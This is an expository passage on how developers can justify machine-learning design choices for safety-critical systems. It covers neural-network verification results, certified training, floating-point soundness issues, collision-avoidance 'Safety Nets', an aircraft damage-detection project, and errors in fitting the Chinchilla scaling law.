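Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates a lower limit from the samples. If this limit is 0.99 at 99.9% confidence, $\sigma = 0.25$, and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the guaranteed radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$. That would allow a single pixel value to change by more than half its range. But a change spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values can move each one by only 0.0015, less than half a brightness step.

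Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their classifier was correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of the test images. More noise can extend the radius but makes the images harder to recognise, so the choice of $\sigma$ needs its own justification.

At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so certifying all 208,884 of SMIRK's verification images could produce about 209 wrong certificates on average. Speed is another obstacle for a braking system. With 1,000 noisy copies of each image, SMIRK's detector would have to run at least 10,000 times a second to meet its speed requirement.

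### What the tools can prove

The latest competition took place in July 2026, with thirteen tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first, as in each of the previous five years, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. Each tool was allowed 147.5 hours in total to attempt every problem.

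The 2025 results for α,β-CROWN show how much depends on the type of network:

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice (synthetic) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | about 10 minutes | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 125 | 0 | 75 |
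| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | up to 8 minutes | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 minutes | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Lattice networks with up to 67 million weights were easy because they have only two inputs, so the verifier can divide the input region into small pieces. The result for VGG16, a standard image classifier, is also less impressive than it looks, because the 18 problems ranged from changing one pixel to changing them all, and a network has far fewer unstable units when only a few pixels can vary.

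These shares are also not estimates of how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems, the organisers' contributors removed images that a simple method could verify, so the remaining images are harder to verify. They also removed most images with an easily found counterexample.

The traffic-sign results show how a network can pass a conventional test and still fail on images very close to the ones it got right. Two of the three networks classified over 95% of German test signs correctly, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 43 of 45 problems and proved none. The problems used only three images per network and allowed changes of up to 15 brightness steps, so 43 of 45 is not an estimate for all signs.

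Verifiers can contain bugs. The 2025 competition included a set of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof was probably a mistake. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The α,β-CROWN team designed this set, and its tool found all 50 counterexamples. On the CIFAR-100 problems, valid counterexamples contradicted 19 of NNV's claims under one of the two scoring rules. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

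An assessor should ask how the developer checked the verifier. Running a second, independently written tool is a sensible precaution. Such checks may matter more as AI-written tools become common. Vibecheck's developers, for example, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

### Architecture and the difficulty of a proof

A developer who needs a proof can choose an architecture that makes one easier. A network that uses ReLU has a finite number of cases, and in each case its output is a linear function of its input. A network that uses a curved activation function, such as the sigmoid, cannot be split into finitely many linear cases, so the verifier has to keep dividing the region it is checking until its bounds are tight enough. Some verifiers accept only ReLU, so any other activation function also leaves the developer with fewer tools.

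Transformers are harder still to verify because they multiply quantities that all depend on the input. The competition's two transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced one standard component, layer normalisation, with another. The networks classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. They have about a fiftieth as many weights as the TinyImageNet network, but α,β-CROWN still left 75 of the 200 problems undecided.

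A wider layer has more units that could be unstable and loosens the interval bounds in the next layer. If a unit adds up $n$ inputs, each uncertain by $\pm\delta$, using weights of typical size $w$, its uncertainty is about $\pm n w \delta$. Common ways of setting the starting weights make $w$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the uncertainty still grows with $\sqrt{n}$, and making the layer four times as wide would roughly double it. This is only a rough guide because training changes the weights, but it explains why a developer might prefer the narrowest network that meets the accuracy target.

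Two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. For example, a stable unit with an input $z$ between 1 and 3 simply outputs $z$. A developer could write the same thing as

$$z = 2 + \text{ReLU}(z - 2) - \text{ReLU}(2 - z),$$

which replaces one stable unit with two unstable ones. A tool called ReluSplitter makes networks harder to verify in a similar spirit, by turning stable units into unstable ones without changing the function. In a 2025 set that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the problems and the next-best tool solved 35%.

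Training can push in the opposite direction. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, first encouraged many weights to become zero, which was enough to make some previously intractable problems tractable. They then added a term to the loss that rewards stable units. For a unit with input between $l$ and $u$, the term is

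$$-\tanh(1 + l\,u).$$

If the unit is unstable, $l$ and $u$ have opposite signs and their product is negative. Training can lower the loss by moving both to the same side of zero. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ the term is 0, and with $l = 1$ and $u = 3$ it is almost −1. Training with this term made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster.

Each unstable unit that training removes can halve the number of cases, so removing ten could cut the worst-case number by a factor of about a thousand. But a network whose units are all stable over a region is a linear formula there, so the developer has to check that the extra term has not reduced accuracy too much.

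### Certified training and its cost in accuracy

*Certified training* makes provable robustness part of the training objective. For each training image, the software uses interval arithmetic to calculate a range for each network output that covers the whole region around the image. It then computes the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ for the worst outputs in those ranges. Minimising this loss favours weights that keep the ranges narrow and on the correct side of the decision boundary.

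Because the intervals are too wide, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ overstates the true worst-case loss. Another estimate, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, is the loss on the worst image that a quick search can find, which may understate it. A recent method called MTL-IBP mixes the two:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ generally makes the network easier to verify but less accurate on ordinary images.

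The loss of accuracy is substantial. De Palma and colleagues (2024), who introduced MTL-IBP, reported these results on the CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Permitted change per pixel value | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correct and provably robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | about 80% | about 63% |
| 8/255 | about 53% | about 35% |

After ordinary training, the ResNet18 network that Bazinet and colleagues used correctly classified about 94% of the same test images. Part of the difference comes from the architecture, but certified training lowers accuracy by far more than most safety-critical systems could tolerate. SMIRK, for example, beat its target for finding pedestrians by only 1.4 points.

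Progress since then has been modest. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared four methods, running 300 training trials per method on each task to find the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. At the smaller radius on CIFAR-10, better tuning of the SABR method raised both kinds of accuracy by more than one percentage point over earlier results. At the larger radius, they found that progress had stalled and that the oldest method was still competitive.

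Their comparison also shows how much unequal tuning can affect results. Once they properly searched the settings of CROWN-IBP, an older method, its ordinary accuracy rose nearly six points above the best published results.

Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test set. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos did so in their main experiments to make the results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation data. Every method did worse in the repeated search, so the published accuracies are somewhat too high.

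Verification took much of the computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, checking the MTL-IBP networks for the smaller radius took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and led to the same choice of best configurations. A developer could therefore compare settings with a short time limit and use a long one only for the model it will deploy.

### Properties that nobody can write down

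All these methods need a precise property, and no one has a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian". Robustness avoids the need for one by starting from an image that a person has labelled and requiring the network's answer to stay the same for slightly altered versions of it. This is a much weaker property than correctness, because a network that answers "pedestrian" to every image is robust.

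The regions these proofs cover are also small. One competition task tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after camera movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems, 94 of them with proofs. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels a hundredth of a millimetre in about half a microsecond.

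Verifying more images does not close this gap. At 100 seconds per image, verifying SMIRK's 208,884 verification images would take one machine about 242 days, and the next image from the camera would almost certainly still lie outside all the verified regions. A developer can still use the share of provably robust images to estimate how many new images would pass. If 63% of 10,000 independent test images pass, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that at least 61.8% of new images from the same distribution would pass. This does not prove that any particular new image is robust.

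Object detectors raise a further difficulty because they output a set of boxes. A 2025 competition task uses a simplified version of YOLO, the family SMIRK's detector belongs to, with a much smaller network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires at least one box to keep identifying the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 61 of 72 problems. The property allows extra boxes, so a network could satisfy it and still raise false alarms that make a car brake unnecessarily.

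Some developers put a second network in front of the one they want to verify. This *generator* turns a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, into a camera image. The combined network has only five inputs, and the developer can check whether it estimates the distance correctly for every combination of input values in a range. In 2025, several tools settled all 21 problems of this kind, with nine proofs and twelve counterexamples. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so the developer also needs evidence that real images look like the generated ones.

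Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are physical measurements. In one set of competition problems, the task is to determine whether a controller with two to six inputs meets a safety condition over the whole stated range of the system's states. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, half of them with proofs. Such a proof can cover an operational design domain, which no collection of image neighbourhoods can do, but it depends on how accurately the equations describe the physical system.

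### Real numbers and deployed code

Even a correct proof may not apply to the program that runs in the vehicle. Such proofs, like Certigrad's theorem, usually concern exact real numbers. The deployed program rounds its results, so even the order of the additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 from left to right because the format cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gives 1.

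Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find cases in which two verifiers gave false assurances. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with an added unit that performs a sum whose result depends on the computer's arithmetic. They used that result to switch on a hidden fault. One network classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

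Another network's results depended on the order in which numbers were added. On the same graphics processor with the same software, it scored 0.11% when processing one image at a time and 98.11% when processing batches of ten. A developer who tested in batches would have missed the fault, which would then appear in a car that processes each camera image separately.

Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers on these networks, and none detected all the faults. All eight missed the fault that depends on precision. They also missed a fault that only a few orders of addition would trigger, although this fault never appeared in the eight computing environments the researchers tested.

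These networks were deliberately sabotaged. Rounding usually changes an ordinary network's output only slightly, but that can still decide whether a property holds when the output is close to the limit. In the 2025 competition, the organisers found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Since 2026, they have counted a counterexample against a rival tool's proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance on a fixed version of the reference software. They don't penalise the tool that found the counterexample if the counterexample's output misses the required value by at most 0.0001.

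A developer could try to prove the property with a margin, for example that the correct class wins by at least 0.01. This works if rounding can never change the scores by that much, but the developer would need to prove that too. Szász and colleagues consider a deterministic program more promising. If the developer fixes the precision, rounding rule and order of every operation, interval arithmetic that follows the same steps gives valid bounds for the deployed code. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known maximum rounding error, is another option. Both options restrict the hardware and software the developer can use.

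### Proofs and the choice of learning algorithm

A proof shows that one trained network satisfies one property. Like a held-out test, it does not justify the learning rate or other training settings, because the verifier examines only the finished weights.

Retraining changes those weights, so the new network needs new proofs. For 10,000 images at up to 100 seconds each, this could take as long as 278 hours on one machine. A team that retrains monthly could manage that with a few machines, but it should also expect proofs to fail for some images that were provably robust before. The latest competition problem format allows properties that involve more than one network. A developer could in principle use it to check whether the old and new models agree over a region, which may be easier to specify than correct behaviour.

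The developer would have to train several networks and verify each one to claim that the learning algorithm reliably produces verifiable networks. Each result is exact for its own network, but any conclusion about future networks is a statistical inference, so Luo and Barber's limits on black-box tests apply to it.

The need for a proof can still be a good reason for a design choice. Suppose a team compares two controllers that both meet the accuracy target, one a narrow ReLU network and the other a wider network with sigmoid units. The verifier settles every safety property of the narrow network within two minutes, but leaves a third of them undecided for the wider one. If the team planned from the start to rely on formal proofs, it can record this result as its reason for choosing the narrow network, and an assessor can repeat the comparison.

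## Case reports from aviation

Researchers have applied many of these methods to two aviation problems. In collision avoidance, a table gives the correct answer for every input on a grid, so a developer can check a network completely. No such table can exist for finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and several design choices for that problem still have little support after a two-year project.

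### Tables too large for the aircraft

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems intended to replace TCAS II, which often gives pilots false alerts. ACAS Xa, the direct replacement, advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for drones, also advises turns. The designers modeled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action affects the probability of each possible next state. From this model they computed a score for every advisory in every state, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score for the current state.

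*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. A horizontal ACAS Xu table with about 180 times fewer entries still exceeds 2 GB and needs at least 4 GiB of memory to run, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to reproduce the table.

### Proofs of selected properties

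In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of an early prototype that used 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each. They proved, for example, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs do not alter the advisory. Earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

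In the worst case, 300 units require checking $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, cases. Reluplex was practical because it could ignore many of the units during its search. Verifiers have since improved greatly, and in the 2025 competition α,β-CROWN settled every collision-avoidance problem. It found counterexamples for about a quarter of them, so some of these networks violate properties that their developers might want.

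Proofs like these cover only properties someone has written down. Neither of the two "clear of conflict" properties concerns the direction of a turn, so a network could satisfy both and still send a drone left where the table would send it right.

They also cover one decision at a time. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. A *closed-loop* analysis includes this cycle, calculating every position the aircraft could reach and checking that none is too close to the other aircraft. Christensen and colleagues report that Julian and Kochenderfer proved properties of this kind in 2019 for two simplified systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

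A closed-loop proof addresses the risk of collision more directly than a comparison with the table, because a network can disagree with the table in places and still keep the aircraft apart. But the proof depends on assumptions about how both aircraft move. Christensen and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison of verification methods for this task, which found that no existing tool was both complete and able to handle large problems.

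### A network with a table of exceptions

Damour and colleagues (2021) took a different approach for ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues describe in detail. They kept the part of the table that the network got wrong:

1. They divided the input space into boxes, using the values in the table as boundaries.
2. For each box, a verifier checked whether every advisory the network could give there was consistent with the table.
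3. If the verifier could not confirm this, they stored the table's entries for that box in a *safety net*.
4. In operation, the system looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if the current state is not there.

They tried this on a small part of the problem, with both aircraft at constant speed and no time left before their closest approach. Even this part had 304,000 boxes. Their two best designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. The networks took up about 122 MB and 218 MB, and the safety nets only 162 kB and 39 kB.

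The verifier did not have to decide every box, because undecided boxes went into the safety net. However, Damour and colleagues did not publish the details needed to reproduce their results, and they tested only one activation function.

### The German Aerospace Center study

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS and published the code. They replaced the boxes with individual grid points, so they needed no verifier. After training a network, they ran it on every point in the table and stored every wrong answer.

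The network was trained, validated and tested on the whole table. Testing on the training data is normally a serious mistake, but it is acceptable here because the network never has to handle a grid point outside that data. Overfitting is welcome because the aim is to memorise the table. For each subsystem, the best of five training runs was kept. Selecting the best run would make its score look too good on an ordinary test set, but this score has no sampling error because it was calculated from every possible case.

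To choose the design, they compared:

- three activation functions: ReLU, LeakyReLU (which lets a small part of each negative value through) and GELU (a smooth curve);
- 2, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers;
- 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200 units per layer;
- two output encodings: the scores of all the advisories, or a 1 for the best advisory and a 0 for each of the others (*one-hot* encoding).

This makes 120 combinations. With five runs of each, every subsystem needed 600 training runs, or 29,400 for all 49 subsystems. Each run could last up to 10,000 epochs but stopped early if 1,000 epochs passed without improvement.

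ReLU generally left the fewest errors to store. Three to five layers worked best, and beyond 50 to 100 units per layer the typical result hardly improved while the runs varied much more. One-hot encoding reduced the median share of stored points by at least a factor of ten, particularly in smaller networks. The final systems both used ReLU and one-hot encoding:

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
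|---|---|---|
| Possible advisories | 5 | 9 |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers × units | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors stored, in total | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

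Both systems would fit in 512 MB of memory. Computing an advisory on a workstation's processor took 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, far less than the one second available.

The comparison of settings has two weaknesses. First, changing the encoding also changed the loss function, from squared error to cross-entropy, so either change could explain the difference in results. Second, the median is a questionable summary statistic. In the sweep, the median share of stored points was 10 to 100 times lower for VCAS than for HCAS, but in the final systems the share was about six times as large for VCAS as for HCAS. The most likely explanation is that a few VCAS subsystems are much harder than the others. The total size depends on the mean share, so choosing settings by the median may not give the smallest system.

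### When the architecture affects only the cost

The settings don't affect whether a Safety Net agrees with the table on the grid. Even a network that always answered "clear of conflict" would be acceptable in this respect, because the system would store every state that needs a different advisory. The only drawback would be the system's size. Likewise, a poor value for a setting that the paper doesn't discuss, such as the learning rate, would mean more stored errors but no wrong advisories at grid points.

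Retraining is also much less of a problem, because the developer can check the new network on every grid point and build a new table of errors. At the measured speed, checking all 36.5 million VCAS points would take about half an hour. The developer should run the check on the aircraft's own hardware, because a rounding difference could change an advisory when two scores are nearly equal.

Christensen and colleagues argue that this complete check helps meet eleven of EASA's objectives. For LM-04, which asks for a generalisation bound, they report a gap of exactly zero on the grid. Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into one part that applies before training and one that applies after. Christensen and colleagues expect a Safety Net to satisfy the second part, but concede that theoretical bounds are still too loose for the first.

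Their list omits LM-02, LM-07, LM-08 and LM-11, which cover the choice of settings and the behaviour of the training procedure. An applicant would still have to address these, but could give much simpler reasons. For example, if the width cannot affect the advisories on the grid, the applicant need only say that it gave the smallest system that fits in memory.

### An encoding result that did not transfer

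Damour and colleagues had found the opposite for encoding. Networks trained to predict the scores did better than those trained to pick the best advisory. A developer who relied on their result for HCAS or VCAS would have chosen the worse option, even though both studies were about compressing collision-avoidance tables.

Christensen and colleagues think the architectures explain the difference. Damour and colleagues had tried classification with only one design, a wide network designed to predict scores. The later study used narrower networks with the same number of units in every layer. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different tables and checked the networks in different ways. Training both architectures with both encodings on the same table would test it.

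In another example, ReLU did better than LeakyReLU, although earlier research on general tasks had often found the opposite. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU suits the sharp boundaries between advisories, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately. They also make a testable prediction that HCAS should need to store fewer errors if the network receives the sine and cosine of each angle, because −180° and 180° are the same direction but far apart as numbers.

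### Between the grid points

The guarantee applies only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest one. The HCAS grid has points at ranges of 5,000 and 7,000 feet but none between them, so the system would treat an aircraft 5,900 feet away as 5,000 feet away. It also rounds directions to the nearest 9 degrees. The original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring scores, which a Safety Net with one-hot encoding cannot do because it no longer has the scores. Damour and colleagues' method covers the space between grid points, but they applied it to a much smaller part of the problem.

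HCAS and VCAS are also much simpler than the real systems. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at exactly 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,013 feet per second). Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points per ACAS Xu subsystem, over 20,000 times as many as in HCAS. They expect a full-size Safety Net to be considerably larger than theirs.

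The claimed memory reductions, by factors of about 860 for HCAS and 18 for VCAS, are relative to the 4 GiB needed for the ACAS Xu table, which covers many more states than either system. A fairer comparison would be with a plain list of the best advisory at each point of the HCAS and VCAS grids. At one byte per point, the list would take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than half the size of the corresponding Safety Net.

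The study estimates that storing the errors more compactly would reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. The plain VCAS list could also be reduced, to about 17.4 MiB, because half a byte is enough to encode any one of the nine advisories. For these reduced systems, the study gives good reasons for choosing one network over another but no good reason for using a network at all. The argument for a network is stronger at full size, where a list with one byte per entry would need about 1.2 GB for a single ACAS Xu subsystem.

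### Finding dents and lightning strikes

The MLEAP project (Machine Learning Application Approval), in which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis tested generalisation bounds for EASA, also trained networks for ACAS Xu. The consortium wanted 100% agreement with the table, but its slides, *Welcome to the EASA AI Days High-Level Conference* (2024), report good performance short of 100%. A table of exceptions could have corrected the remaining errors.

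In the project's inspection task, a network looks for dents and lightning-strike damage in photographs of aircraft. Storing the network's known errors would not work for this task because a future photograph will almost never match a stored one exactly.

The target was 95%, but the project documents variously describe it as accuracy, average precision and the detection of most of the damage, which are different requirements. *Precision* is the share of reported defects that are real, and *recall* is the share of real defects that the network finds. *Average precision* combines the two over all confidence thresholds.

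The first detectors used YOLOv5, as SMIRK's did. EASA's final report on the project gives an average precision of 61.91% for dents, on 522 test images with 193 defects. Average precision was 69.28% with a lamp shining on the surface and 54.53% without it, because a dent distorts the lamp's beam in a recognisable way. For lightning strikes, average precision was 41%. The test set had only eleven strikes, and the detector found seven. If the strikes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of strikes it detects is 31% to 89%.

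### A comparison with two possible winners

The consortium then tried YOLOv8, a newer version, in three sizes:

| Model | Dents: precision | Dents: recall | Dents: average precision | Strikes: precision | Strikes: recall | Strikes: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, small | 69.4% | 64.3% | 64.4% | 69.9% | 50% | 54.5% |
| YOLOv8, small | 86.3% | 84.9% | 89.2% | 98.9% | 38.5% | 44.8% |
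| YOLOv8, medium | 85.9% | 82.1% | 88.6% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 26.8% |
| YOLOv8, large | 88.5% | 79.7% | 86.6% | 90.1% | 15.4% | 28.3% |

The small YOLOv8 model found about 268 of the 316 dents, compared with about 203 for YOLOv5. This is good evidence that this particular trained model detects dents better, but weaker evidence that the newer architecture does. According to EASA's report, the YOLOv5 model has 7.5 million weights and the small YOLOv8 model has up to 30 million, so the greater size may explain part of the gain. The report also gives only one result per model and doesn't show how results vary between random seeds. The small and medium YOLOv8 models differ by only about nine dents, which could easily be due to chance.

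The report calls the large model the best for dents, but it is best only in precision. For lightning strikes, the report concludes that YOLOv8 outperforms YOLOv5 and meets the target, again because of its precision. But the small YOLOv8 model found only five of the 13 strikes, and YOLOv5 had higher recall and average precision than any YOLOv8 model. An inspector using the tool would probably worry more about missed damage than false alarms, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer YOLOv8 for strikes.

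These figures may also be too high, because they seem to come from validation images. The comparison used 1,044 images for dents and six for strikes, which match the sizes of the project's validation sets, not its test sets.

The project's work on speech recognition for air traffic control has a similar problem. Airbus's own model did very well on Airbus recordings, which came from a few French airports, but poorly on public recordings from elsewhere in Europe. The transformer models in the comparison had been trained on public recordings, so comparing them before any further training cannot show whether the architecture or the training data mattered more. The consortium also trained some transformers further on Airbus data, which makes the comparison on Airbus recordings fairer.

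### What the other methods added

The consortium calculated generalisation bounds for both YOLO versions before training, but the values were too large to help choose between them. YOLOv5's loss also has no fixed maximum, partly because it depends on how many defects an image contains. Bounds that assume a maximum, such as Bousquet and Elisseeff's, therefore do not apply to it directly.

The consortium tested the stability of training by removing more and more of the training images. For dents photographed without the lamp, accuracy held steady until 75% of the images were gone. For dents lit by the lamp, accuracy stayed at about 0.1 until 55% were gone, then rose suddenly before falling again. A stable procedure should not improve abruptly after losing more than half its data, although chance could explain the rise if each point came from a single run.

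The consortium considers this objective, LM-11, easy to test but sees a high risk that it will be difficult to meet. In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues rate only statistical methods as suitable, because the training algorithm is probably still too large for formal methods.

Formal methods worked better on trained models, but only for small changes to particular images. Numalis's verifier calculated how much such changes could alter the detector's outputs. For one correctly identified dent, the network's confidence in the type of dent stayed between 0.99727 and 0.99728, which shows that its answer is stable under small changes to that photograph.

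The consortium used a simpler task, recognising craters in images from space, to test how quickly such proofs become harder. Its better method proved 1,212 of 1,312 cases stable for changes of one brightness step per pixel, but only 157 for changes of two steps. The consortium could not tell whether the network was that fragile or the method was too imprecise.

Blurring the inspection photographs and changing their brightness revealed a clearer weakness. Performance fell for both kinds of dent, and fell further without the lamp. When the consortium examined which units in the network responded to the images, it found no sign that the model had learnt from artificially altered training images, although these had seemed an obvious remedy.

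### Choices that remained unsupported

After all these tests, the evidence for the inspection system's main design choices is uneven:

| Choice | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 instead of YOLOv5, for dents | Much better precision and recall | Repeated runs, networks of equal size, fresh test images |
| YOLOv8 instead of YOLOv5, for strikes | Higher precision for two of the three sizes, but lower recall for all three | Enough strikes to compare the models |
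| A separate network for each type of damage | Simple to train | A way to tell which type of damage is present, which the finished system needs |
| 100 epochs, batches of 16, learning rate of 0.01 | Listed in the report | A reason for each value, or results with other values |
| Lamp shining on the surface | Nearly 15 points higher average precision for dents | Tests on the same dents with and without the lamp |

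In collision avoidance, failing to justify the learning rate could lead to a system that is larger than necessary. In damage detection, it could lead to missed damage, and the developer has no complete check that would catch the problem. Carefully comparing learning rates would help for dents, where the project had 3,659 training images. It would be premature for lightning strikes, because with 28 training images and three test images, the results could not reliably distinguish a good setting from a bad one.

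More photographs of lightning strikes would therefore be more useful than another architecture. To show with 95% confidence that a detector finds at least 95% of strikes, the developer would need at least 59 independent test strikes.

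## Evidence from small models for the design of large ones

The aircraft inspection project could have trained each of its detectors ten more times, because they were small. Developers of the largest language models usually get a single attempt, with one seed and one combination of settings, because one training run can cost many millions of dollars. They instead test their choices on small models and extrapolate to the large one.

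Evidence from small models is about the learning algorithm, since the large model doesn't exist yet. It depends on the assumption that what holds for small models also holds for one that takes thousands of times as much computing. This assumption can fail even for a carefully tested choice. For example, Wen, Hall and colleagues measured a speed-up over AdamW of about 1.4-fold on models with 100 million weights, but 1.1-fold on their largest models.

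### Fitting a scaling law

A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. For language models, the data consist of *tokens* (words or parts of words), and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next one. The usual form is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer uses the formula like this:

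1. Train many small models with different values of $N$ and $D$, and record each one's final loss.
2. Search for the five constants that best match the recorded losses.
3. Fix the budget. Training takes roughly $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget means that a larger model gets fewer tokens.
4. Find the split with the lowest predicted loss. Calculus gives the condition $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, so the best size grows in proportion to $C^a$, with $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$.
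5. Train the large model and compare its loss with the prediction.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula to 240 training runs and got $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. With these constants, the predictions for three models are:

| Weights | Training tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Predicted loss |
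|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The largest model takes 4,900 times as much computing as the smallest. For the same budget, the condition in step 4 gives an optimum of about 73 billion weights and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per weight.

### A fitting error that changed the recommendation

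The 240 runs came from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They concluded that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double the training data. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, with the same amount of computing as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and did better on a wide range of tasks. This is good evidence for their conclusion because Chinchilla was much larger than any of the small models, although the comparison rests on a single training run for each of the two models.

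Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. Two gave about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The third, which used the formula above, gave about 70, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. A developer with Chinchilla's budget who followed the third estimate would have trained a model of about 37 billion weights on 2.6 trillion tokens.

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the coloured dots in a published chart and repeated the fit. Their result agreed with the other two methods. One of the original authors then traced the discrepancy to the fitting program, which had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the optimiser stop before it had found the best values for the five constants, so the recommended size was off by almost half. An assessor who asks for the reasons behind a large model's settings should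 also ask how the developer checked the fit.

The same error made the result look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval for $a$ of 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018. With their 80% interval for $a$, the best model size after a 4,900-fold increase in computing could be about 20% larger or smaller than predicted, compared with less than half a percent for the reported interval. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) rechecked the same chart and found an interval about 0.045 wide, centred near 0.50. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each repeated fit from the finished fit, a common shortcut.

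Even the number of weights is uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compares the model sizes reported by Hoffmann and colleagues with sizes calculated from the standard formula, and for the smallest models the reported sizes are 5–7% higher. If the percentage difference were the same at every size, it would change $A$ but not the exponents.

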